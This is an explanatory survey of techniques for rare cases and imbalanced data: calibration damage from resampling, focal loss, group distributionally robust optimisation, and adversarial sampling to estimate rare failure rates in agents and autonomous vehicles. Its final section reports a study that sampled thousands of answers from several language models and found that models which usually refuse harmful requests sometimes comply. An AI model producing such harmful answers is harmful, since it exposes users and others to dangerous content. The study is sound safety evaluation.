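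The cause is probably the same one that made weights lose their effect in large neural networks. The sepsis model used only each patient's age, sex and number of sepsis episodes. Patients who matched on all three got the same predicted probability, based on the death rate in their group, and duplicating the deaths raised that rate. The blood-sugar forest had 50 features, enough to separate almost every training case from the others, so extra copies of the rare cases changed little. Undersampling is different because it removes healthy cases, including those that most resemble a new healthy patient.

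Carriero and colleagues' simulations fit this account. The two combinations whose Brier scores did not deteriorate under severe imbalance were random forests and XGBoost with oversampling. The account is incomplete, though, because their random forest with oversampling overestimated risks in the intensive-care data.

It also helps explain why Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found much less harm. Liu tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets, using expected calibration error (ECE) as the main measure. ECE groups predictions into bins, usually ten, by their stated probability. Each bin has a gap between the average stated probability and the fraction of cases that had the outcome, and the ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. For example, if 900 patients have an average stated risk of 2% and 1% fall ill, while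 another 100 have a stated risk of 40% and 20% fall ill, the ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, because a model that gives everyone the base rate has an ECE of zero.

| Treatment | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
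| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

Four of the five datasets had at most 3.2 common cases for each rare one, so balancing them needed only a small weight. The fifth had 70, and a weight that large should have greatly inflated the predicted risks, but the ECE rose only from 0.008 to 0.009. Duplicating the rare cases in the same dataset raised it only to 0.010. The models seem to have been flexible enough to fit their training cases so closely that neither weights nor copies had much effect. This is more plausible than Liu's conclusion that the harm comes from altering the data and not from reweighting the loss, because duplication alters the data and did little harm here.

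Undersampling the fifth dataset raised the ECE to 0.395. It left only about 50 training cases, and Liu attributes most of the increase to the small sample, because a balanced random subsample of the same size did equally badly (0.397). But both samples were balanced, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. Fifty cases drawn at the natural ratio would have included about one positive, and a model trained on them would have predicted low risks for nearly everyone. The small sample probably raised the error further by preventing the model from recognising the obvious negatives, but the high predicted risks came from the balancing.

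### Undoing the damage

For logistic regression, balancing does little more than multiply the odds by w, so dividing by w repairs the probabilities almost completely. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used the original training data to refit a single constant, added to the log odds, for each balanced model. The median intercepts returned to between −0.07 and 0.03. The exception was a model with 24 predictors that undersampling had left with about 25 patients of each kind. It could separate the two groups perfectly, so its scores grew without limit and adding a constant could not sensibly correct them.

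Carriero and colleagues report that recalibration couldn't always correct the predicted risks, but they too adjusted only that one number. Adjusting it fixes risks that are too high on average, but not the error that oversampling often produced when the outcome was very rare, in which high risks were too high and low risks too low.

Platt scaling adjusts the spread as well, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls. Designers fit both on cases held back from training. In Liu's experiments, either method reduced the ECE of the SMOTE models to less than half that of the untreated ones. Liu did not recalibrate the untreated models, so this doesn't show that SMOTE with recalibration is better than recalibration alone. The small gain in AUC from SMOTE also disappeared, partly because recalibration used 30% of the training data. Liu also didn't recalibrate the undersampled models,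 which had the worst damage.

The inverse formula needs no extra data, but it can fail outside simple models. When Liu applied it to gradient boosting with SMOTE, the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are. The formula would also overcorrect a model that had not inflated its predicted risks by the full factor of w.

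Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, found a similar problem with plain undersampling. They predicted fires caused by people in a region of Alberta. Each training record covered a 10-kilometre square on one day, and 0.06% of the records contained a fire. They kept between 1% and 10% of the records without fires, trained random forests and applied the inverse formula. When they varied the number of records kept and a technical setting of the forest, the highest predicted number of fires over the test years was more than 40% above the lowest, although neither choice should have affected the prediction.

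Part of the reason is that the inverse formula magnifies small differences near 100%. In a simulation that kept 3% of the common cases, two forests with almost the same average prediction had maximum predictions of 98.4% and 95.2%. The correction reduced these to 64.9% and 37.3%. Phelps and colleagues recommend methods that learn the correction from data.

Successfully correcting the predicted probabilities usually recovers those an unweighted model would have given. The correction is worthwhile only if balancing improved the ranking, as it sometimes did for random forests and support vector machines.

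### Focal loss

The class weight above depends on the outcome. Focal loss makes the weight depend on the model's own prediction. If p is now the probability that the model gives to the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ × log p.

Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for object detectors, multiplies the cross-entropy on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if p is 0.9, and 0.81 if p is 0.1. Object detectors must pick out a few objects among a huge number of background patches, most of which are easy, and the weight stops these easy patches from dominating the loss. However, it favours hard examples whether or not they are rare.

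Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that a model which minimises the focal loss still gives its highest score to the most likely class, but that the scores aren't the true probabilities. Focal loss is therefore not strictly proper. With two classes and γ = 2, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is about 69% for a class whose true probability is 90%, and about 15% for one whose true probability is 1%. With two classes, focal loss always pulls predictions towards 50% without crossing it, whereas a class weight can push a 5% risk to 50% or beyond. So minimising the focal loss exactly wouldn't by itself make a classifier flag more rare cases at the usual 50% threshold, and the benefit has to come from how the loss changes what the model learns during training.

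Charoenphakdee and colleagues give a formula that recovers the true probability from the report:

true probability of class i = h(qᵢ)/Σ h(qⱼ), where h(q) = q/[(1 − q)^γ − γ(1 − q)^(γ−1) × q log q].

Here qᵢ is the score for class i, and the sum covers all the classes.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) nevertheless recommend focal loss as a way to get better probabilities. They start with an overconfident network. Under cross-entropy, the scores keep growing late in training, so the network also becomes more confident about new pictures it gets wrong. Focal loss slows this growth. At 90% confidence and γ = 2, an example's gradient is only about 3% of what it would be under cross-entropy.

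The underconfidence that focal loss encourages can cancel a network's overconfidence, so the best γ depends on how overconfident the network would otherwise have been. On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories, Charoenphakdee and colleagues got the lowest calibration error with γ = 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer network and 2 for a 110-layer network. When they trained the largest network on only a tenth of the data, the best value was 3. For networks with standard training on CIFAR-10, their correction formula made calibration worse because it removed the underconfidence that had offset the overconfidence. On most of 30 other datasets, cross-entropy gave better probabilities than uncorrected focal loss.

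*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have also reported better calibration from inverse focal loss, which weights examples by (1 + p)^γ and so favours easy ones. Emphasising hard cases can't be the whole reason for the improvement if emphasising easy ones sometimes works too.

### When weighting still makes sense

Some classifiers, such as spam filters, are used only for their decisions, so inflated probabilities do no harm because nobody reads them. Weighting may even work better than moving the threshold if the model is too simple to be right everywhere, because it makes the model fit the boundary more accurately where the decision is made. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark by Kovács on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. They also cite later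 work by Elor and Averbuch-Elor, who found that balancing helped weak learners like these but not strong ones.

If missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, the weight should equal how many times worse it is. Balancing the classes instead sets the weight to the ratio of their frequencies. The suicide model's weights imply that missing one death is exactly as bad as 124 false alarms, and that number would have been different if suicide had been more common in the data. Using a threshold also lets each hospital choose its own without retraining the model.

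The inflated probability is correct if the outcome is more common in use than in training and the weight equals the odds of the outcome in use divided by its odds in training. Suppose 1% of the patients in the training data had a disease and 10% of those at a specialist clinic have it. The weight is then (1/9)/(1/99) = 11, and a patient whose risk would be 5% in the training population has a risk of about 37% at the clinic. This holds only under target shift, where ill patients have the same mix of characteristics in both places, and so do healthy patients. If the clinic's healthy patients were all referred because of suspicious symptoms, they will resemble the ill patients more closely than the healthy people in the training data did, and 37% will be too high.

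## Training for the worst-off group

A class weight usually stays fixed, so the designer has to choose it before knowing which cases the model will get wrong. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead keeps raising the weight of whichever groups have the highest losses. The designer chooses the groups in advance, for example by grouping patients by hospital.

Instead of the average loss over all examples, Group DRO minimises the largest group loss,

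max over groups g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the version that most later work builds on. The objective protects against any change in the mix of groups, because the worst possible mix consists entirely of the worst group. If no group has an average loss above 0.5, the overall average can't exceed 0.5 however common each group turns out to be in use, provided the cases within each group stay the same.

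Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Measure each group's average loss L_g.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(ηL_g), where η is a small constant, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted sum of the group losses.

Suppose a model can output only one number. The right answer is 0 for a common group with 95% of the examples and 2 for a rare group with 5%. With squared error, plain training settles on 0.1, where the loss is 0.01 for the common group and 3.61 for the rare group. The table shows three rounds of Group DRO from that point. The groups start with equal weights, and η and the gradient step size are both 0.2.

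| Round | Output before | Common loss | Rare loss | New common weight | New rare weight | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3.61 | 33% | 67% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.97 | 26% | 74% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 25% | 75% | 1.17 |

After round 3 the common group has the higher loss, 1.36 against 0.69, so its weight starts to rise. The output reverses direction in the sixth round and eventually settles at 1, where both losses are 1 and each group has half the weight. Each rare example then counts 19 times as much as a common one, and a fixed weight of 19 would have led to the same output. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights always reproduces the Group DRO solution when the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), but such weights may not exist for neural networks.

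Lowering the rare group's loss here raises the average loss over all examples from 0.19 to 1, because no single number suits both groups.

### A shortcut that fails on the rare group

The tradeoff can be much smaller when one rule works for every group but the common cases hide it. To study this, Sagawa and colleagues built a benchmark called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, then trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most landbirds appear over land, and about 95% of the waterbirds appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird over land.

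The link between background and bird is a spurious correlation: it holds for most training examples but isn't what makes the label correct. In a picture of a duck on a lake, a model can get the right answer from either the bird or the background, so it wouldn't learn which to use from thousands more such pictures. It can learn this from the 56 waterbirds over land, because it gets them wrong if it relies on the background. This is close to the best case for extra weight on rare examples, because they carry information that the common ones lack and a model that learns to look at the bird can do well on all four combinations of bird and background.

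They also used two existing datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. The smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 sentence pairs.

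### Why Group DRO needed strong regularisation

These are the worst-group accuracies on test data.

| Training | Waterbirds, plain | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, plain | CelebA, Group DRO | MultiNLI, plain | MultiNLI, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

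With standard settings, the networks classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. Even the worst group's training loss was close to zero, so the weights had almost no loss to multiply, much as fixed weights lose their effect in large networks. Group DRO made no difference on CelebA and very little on MultiNLI. The paper's results show a gain of 17 percentage points on Waterbirds, although its text says that group DRO brought no improvement in this setting.

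Sagawa and colleagues then raised the L2 penalty to 10,000 times its usual value for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA, so that the networks could no longer fit all the training data. Under plain training, accuracy on the worst group fell sharply. The Waterbirds network classified only 36% of its worst group correctly even on the training data, compared with 97.5% under Group DRO. As with the hospital's cut-off, some errors were now unavoidable, and the objective determined which group they fell on. A stronger L2 penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

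A model also tends to do worse on new examples from a small group than on the group's training examples. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is adjustable. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 pictures and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. On Waterbirds with the strong L2 penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

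A simpler alternative is to draw from every group equally often throughout training. With each method tuned for worst-group accuracy, equal sampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO, so most of the benefit on these datasets came from simply giving the rare groups more weight. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, slightly below plain training, while Group DRO reached 77.7%. The groups differ in difficulty as well as size, and equal sampling appeared to overemphasise the rarest group at the expense of the others.

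### What the common cases lose

In the same comparison, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4% and lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. If waterbirds over land were the worst group both times, then out of 10,000 pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set, the Group DRO model correctly classifies about 32 more pictures of waterbirds over land and about 380 fewer of the other pictures. This is worthwhile only if the rare group may become common or errors on it do much more harm than other errors.

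Most of this loss seems avoidable, at least on Waterbirds. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, compare Group DRO with deep feature reweighting, which retrains a network's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. On Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting had a worst-group accuracy of 90.2%, against 90.6% for Group DRO. Its average accuracy was 97.0%, against 92.7% for Group DRO, and only 0.3 points below that of plain training. The plainly trained network had apparently learned to recognise the birds but relied too much on the background. On CelebA, though, deep feature reweighting did worse than Group DRO in both worst-group accuracy (80.7% against 89.3%) and average accuracy (90.6% against 92.6%).

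### Finding neglected cases without group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which is expensive and requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) doesn't need group labels. It is the average loss over the worst fraction α of individual cases. For example, if eight of ten cases have a loss of 0.1 and the other two have losses of 2 and 4, CVaR at α = 0.2 is 3. If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the CVaR, so lowering the CVaR also limits the loss of the worst group. In training, each case in the worst fraction gets a weight of 1/α and every other case gets a weight of zero.

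In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train an ordinary model and list the training examples it gets wrong. Then they train a second model with those examples repeated many times. They have to stop training the first model early, because a fully trained network might make no training errors. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. CivilComments is a collection of online comments, in which models tend to mistake harmless mentions of some demographic groups for abuse.

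| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
| CVaR | 75.9% (96.0%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 60.5% (92.5%) |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

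On average, Just Train Twice closed three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between plain training and Group DRO, without group labels on the training data. On CelebA, however, it lost nearly three times as much average accuracy as Group DRO did. The CivilComments result is weaker evidence for either method, because balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as Group DRO.

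On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds over land. Waterbirds over land made up 19% of its errors but only 1.2% of the training data. When Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified picture with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from which groups the misclassified pictures belonged to, rather than from how difficult the individual pictures were.

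CVaR reselects its cases at every step, and on Waterbirds the selection shifted between groups. At times it included as few as 20% of the waterbirds over land. Updating the list in Just Train Twice caused a similar problem. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs and 77.1% with updates every 10.

All the methods that trained without group labels still depended on group labels in the validation data, which Liu and colleagues used to choose settings such as the stopping time. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice reached only 62.5% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 40.6% in CelebA, below the plain models in the table. The labelled set could be small. On Waterbirds, 119 pictures were enough, but with half that number, accuracy on the worst group was 76.0%.

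### When the rare group has few examples

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that giving a small group more weight can't supply the variety it lacks. Jo and colleagues tested this on CelebA by training only on blond men without glasses and testing on blond men with glasses. PDE, the method with the best worst-group accuracy on the original data, saw that accuracy fall from 91.0% to 56.3%, while Group DRO's fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. PDE's average accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.6%, so checking the average alone would have missed the problem.

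Their own method fell less far, from 90.4% to 72.1%. It keeps Group DRO's weights and shifts each example's internal representation a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. The maximum distance is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the size of the example's group, so examples from small groups can move further. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* for groups with noisy or changing data. For each training example, they search for an altered version with a high loss, subtract a penalty for the size of the alteration, and set the group weights from the results.

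In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested Group DRO on much smaller groups. Most of their training sets had 800 pictures, with eight in each rare group. They applied the method to networks that had already learned a shortcut, which is harder than using it from the start. In one task, the shortcut was a watermark that usually accompanied a smile.

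| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, two rare groups | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Smiling, one rare group | 1.0% | 42.7% |
| Blond hair, two rare groups | 38.2% | 39.4% |
| Blond hair, one rare group | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| Cancer in tissue, two rare groups | 9.2% | 53.9% |
| Cancer in tissue, one rare group | 42.1% | 75.6% |

The average of the four group accuracies rose in every task, but by unpredictable amounts. This may be partly because the validation data had only two pictures from each rare group. A model's measured accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a poor basis for choosing settings.

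The most consistent method in the study alters existing pictures to create new members of the rare groups. It reached 84.4% in the smiling task with one rare group. However, a second model, trained on balanced data, checked the altered pictures, and Bender helped to develop the method, so this comparison is not fully independent.

Medical datasets can have even smaller groups. In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) classified chest scans using a training set with only five examples of squamous cell cancer in women. They added a penalty to Group DRO to keep all the weight from going to one group. Without the penalty, the F1 score for this group (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as the best value) was 0.53. At penalty strengths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, it was 0.33, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.32. They recommend 0.5, but such erratic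 results look like chance, since there were only 155 validation scans across all groups.

The printed equations are another reason for doubt. The formula for updating the weights doesn't contain the penalty, and the penalty doesn't depend on the network's parameters. If the code follows those equations, changing the penalty's strength wouldn't affect the weights or the gradient.

Privacy protection can also cancel the extra weight on a rare case, because a common method caps the gradient from each person's data to limit that person's influence on the model. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) instead draw more examples from the worst groups and adjust the cap to match. They report substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, with no loss of average accuracy.

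### High loss also marks bad labels

All these methods treat a high loss as a sign of neglect, but mislabelled and unpredictable cases have high losses too.

Suppose there are two classes and a random 20% of one group's labels are wrong. No model can get its average cross-entropy on that group below 0.50, although it could get close to zero on a group with clean labels. Group DRO keeps its weight on the noisy group even after that group's loss reaches 0.50 and more training can't lower it. At that point, improving the clean group any further doesn't lower the Group DRO objective.

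Wrong labels can also put cases in the wrong group. Waterbirds has about 3,500 landbirds over land. If 1% of all labels were wrong, about 35 of these pictures would count as waterbirds over land and make up nearly 40% of that group. Training would then give each of them a large weight, which would push the network towards the wrong answer. The real dataset contains such errors. Jo and colleagues note that it labels three landbird species as waterbirds, and correcting those labels raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%.

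Wrong labels can also weaken Just Train Twice. Its list of the first model's errors on Waterbirds had about 260 pictures, including 49 waterbirds over land. If another 480 pictures had wrong labels and the first model disagreed with all of those labels, the share of waterbirds over land in the list would drop from 19% to about 7%.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) showed the effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and a related method had lower average and worst-group accuracy than plain training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then removed about a fifth of the training cases in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 with the highest losses under plain training. After this, both methods became stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels hurt both methods badly but barely affected plain training.

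Their remedy, also called DORO, ignores the highest losses in each batch and applies CVaR or the related method to the rest. In a batch of 100 cases, it might discard the five with the highest losses and then average the worst 20% of the remaining 95. This improved accuracy and stability on the original COMPAS data, but DORO may discard the cases it should protect. On Waterbirds, 5% of the training data is 240 pictures, and only 56 pictures show waterbirds over land. If those 56 had the highest losses, DORO would remove the whole group.

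Selection by reducible loss tries to separate errors that training can fix from those it can't. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (2022) defines this as

reducible loss = current model's loss − loss of a model trained on separate, held-out data.

If a neglected example has a loss of 3.0 under the current model and 0.5 under the held-out model, its reducible loss is 2.5. A mislabelled example might have losses of 4.0 and 4.2, so its reducible loss is −0.2, and the method would skip it even though its current loss is higher. An example that the model has already learned also scores near zero. The method can fail when the held-out model's data contain the same spurious correlation, because that model may also misclassify waterbirds over land. The method would then skip them as if they were mislabelled.

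Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, weight training examples by their features rather than their loss. They start with a small validation set that has reliable labels and known groups, and give its rare groups more weight. Each training example is then weighted by how well its features match those of validation examples with the same label. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird should match poorly and get a low weight. The researchers report better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, even when the wrong labels are concentrated in the rare groups. Someone still has to find and label enough rare cases for the validation set.

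### Worst-group training for language models

Language-model developers face a similar problem when they decide how much of the training text should come from web pages, books, code and other sources. DoReMi, one of the methods cited in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), runs Group DRO on a small model, with each source as a group. The resulting weights set the proportions of text for training a larger model. Some sources are inherently harder to predict than others, so DoReMi compares the small model's loss on each source with a reference model's loss, much as reducible loss does for single examples.

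Researchers have since applied these objectives to later stages of training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses Group DRO in reinforcement learning for reasoning. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) is one of several papers on robust versions of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers that people have ranked.

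Preference data can create the same conflict as the one-number example. Suppose one group, with 90% of raters, prefers answer A to answer B, and a second group, with the other 10%, prefers B. Plain cross-entropy training leads the model to predict a 90% chance that a rater will choose A. Group DRO leads it to predict 50%, because any other prediction would raise the loss of one of the groups. Unlike the images in Waterbirds, the answers contain no feature that works for both groups. The model could do better for both only if its input identified the rater's group.

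## Finding rare failures by adversarial sampling

Group DRO can raise the weight of a rare group only if the training data contain some of its members. If a learner fails once in 100,000 trials, an ordinary dataset may contain no failures. Adversarial sampling means choosing cases by searching for ones where the learner fails. Testers use it to measure how often the learner fails, and developers use it to collect training examples that should make failures less frequent. Testers can correct for the excess of hard cases by reweighting the results to match how often each case occurs naturally, but developers usually train on the mix as it is.

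### Why ordinary testing is slow

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each trial fails independently with a small probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n trials reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials to detect with that probability. A tester who has run 300,000 trials without a failure can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 100,000.

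A single failure gives a very rough idea of the failure rate. To estimate the rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, a tester needs about (1.645/0.3)², or 30, failures. If 1 in 100,000 trials fails, that takes about 3 million trials.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found that random testing could easily miss the falls of a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. A typical trained version fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95% chance of seeing a fall would have required over 300,000 episodes, more than they had used to train it. They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions by random testing, but 36 never fell during the test, so they couldn't tell which of those was most reliable.

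### Tilting the test and weighting back

Suppose a car meets icy roads on 0.1% of its trips, crashes on 1% of those trips and never crashes otherwise. Its overall crash rate is 1 in 100,000 trips. A tester who can run 10,000 simulated trips would expect 0.1 crashes from ordinary testing. If she makes half of the trips icy, she would expect 50.

Each icy trip then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each other trip a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. The estimated crash rate is the total weight of the crashes divided by the number of trips:

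(50 × 0.002)/10,000 = 0.00001,

which is 1 in 100,000. The typical error is about 14%, because the estimate rests on about 50 crashes. Ordinary testing would need 5 million trips to be as precise.

This is the same importance weighting that corrected the shortage of night driving in the training data. Here, though, the tester can produce as many rare cases as she likes, so each one gets a tiny weight and the average becomes more reliable instead of less.

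If she forgets the weights, she will report a crash rate of 50/10,000, or 0.5%, which is 500 times too high.

A type of failure that she hasn't thought of causes the opposite error. Suppose the car also crashes on one in 50,000 trips without ice, perhaps because of low sun. The true crash rate is now about 3 in 100,000. Her test includes 5,000 trips without ice, and in about 90% of such tests, none of those trips will end in a crash. She will then report a rate of 1 in 100,000, a third of the true figure, with an apparent error of only 14%. In the other 10% of tests, a single crash with a weight of 2 will raise the estimate to about 21 in 100,000, seven times the true rate. The average over many tests is correct, but someone who runs only one will usually get a figure that is too low and looks precise. If she had made every trip icy, she could never have found the other crashes.

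### Learning where failures are likely

Testers often don't know in advance which conditions cause failures. Uesato and colleagues learned which conditions were risky from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the agent's stage of training. To find a failure, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

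To measure the failure rate, the researchers sampled starting conditions in proportion to their natural frequency times the square root of their predicted chance of failure, then reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If two starting conditions are equally common but one has 100 times the predicted chance of failure, the test uses that one ten times as often.

| Episodes needed | Simulated driving | Humanoid |
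|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor typically made the search for a failure 198 times faster in driving and 3,100 times faster for the humanoid, but it made estimating the failure rate only 14 and 34 times faster. Estimation sped up less because a good estimate needs a fair sample of every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one.

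They also reran the starting positions from which the humanoid had fallen during training. This usually found a fall within about 10,000 episodes, but it found none for one version that still fell from other positions. That version had apparently learned to handle those starts without becoming safe in general.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the risk of failure from some starting conditions, the estimated failure rate will often be too low. They suggest also running an ordinary random test and trusting its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help with failures too rare for random testing to find.

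### Driving tests

Feng, Sun and colleagues applied the method to whole traffic scenes in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). In their simulation, the vehicles around the one being tested behave as drivers do in recorded traffic, except at selected moments, when a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Most moments of driving carry no risk of a crash and would obscure the useful ones, so the researchers dropped more than 99% of the time steps when they trained this network.

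On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 310 runs in this environment and once in 6.3 million runs in natural traffic. The unweighted crash rate was therefore about 20,000 times too high. After weighting, the two rates agreed to within the precision of the tests. Reaching a 30% margin of error took an average of 91,000 runs, compared with 190 million in natural traffic.

One variant of the method trained the network on runs generated by its current choices. Crashes became steadily more frequent during training, but the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate. A test that produces more crashes can still miss some of the ways a car crashes.

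Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while feeding simulated traffic to its software. They reached the same margin of error after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. With natural traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million runs on each.

Weighting the results back gives crash rates for the tester's model of natural traffic, which may differ from real traffic. Feng and colleagues varied the roads and the behaviour of other vehicles but not, for example, the weather. If a model makes cut-ins half as common as they are in real traffic, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be about half the true rate, and adding more runs won't correct the error.

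*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) also shifts the behaviour of one nearby vehicle at a time towards riskier manoeuvres. It scores each possible manoeuvre by multiplying its natural frequency by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash, using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. The vehicle's manoeuvre is then drawn from a weighted average of the natural distribution and the one based on these scores. If the natural distribution has a 90% share, every manoeuvre keeps at least 90% of its usual probability, so its importance weight at that moment can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. This prevents extreme weights, but dangers that the scores miss will still appear only about as often as in ordinary testing.

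Failures are harder to find in commercial driving systems than in the simple driving programs used in many academic studies. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of two learned search methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. The methods found failures where random testing had found none.

A long list of failures may contain only a few distinct problems. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) discusses 52 failure scenarios, of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from these only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive. The review also criticises failure rates published without evidence that they reflect real-world driving.

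### Rare answers from language models

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request many times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. They checked one answer to each request, built from the model's most likely words, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

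| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even very low failure rates matter when a model is heavily used. If a model receives a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average.

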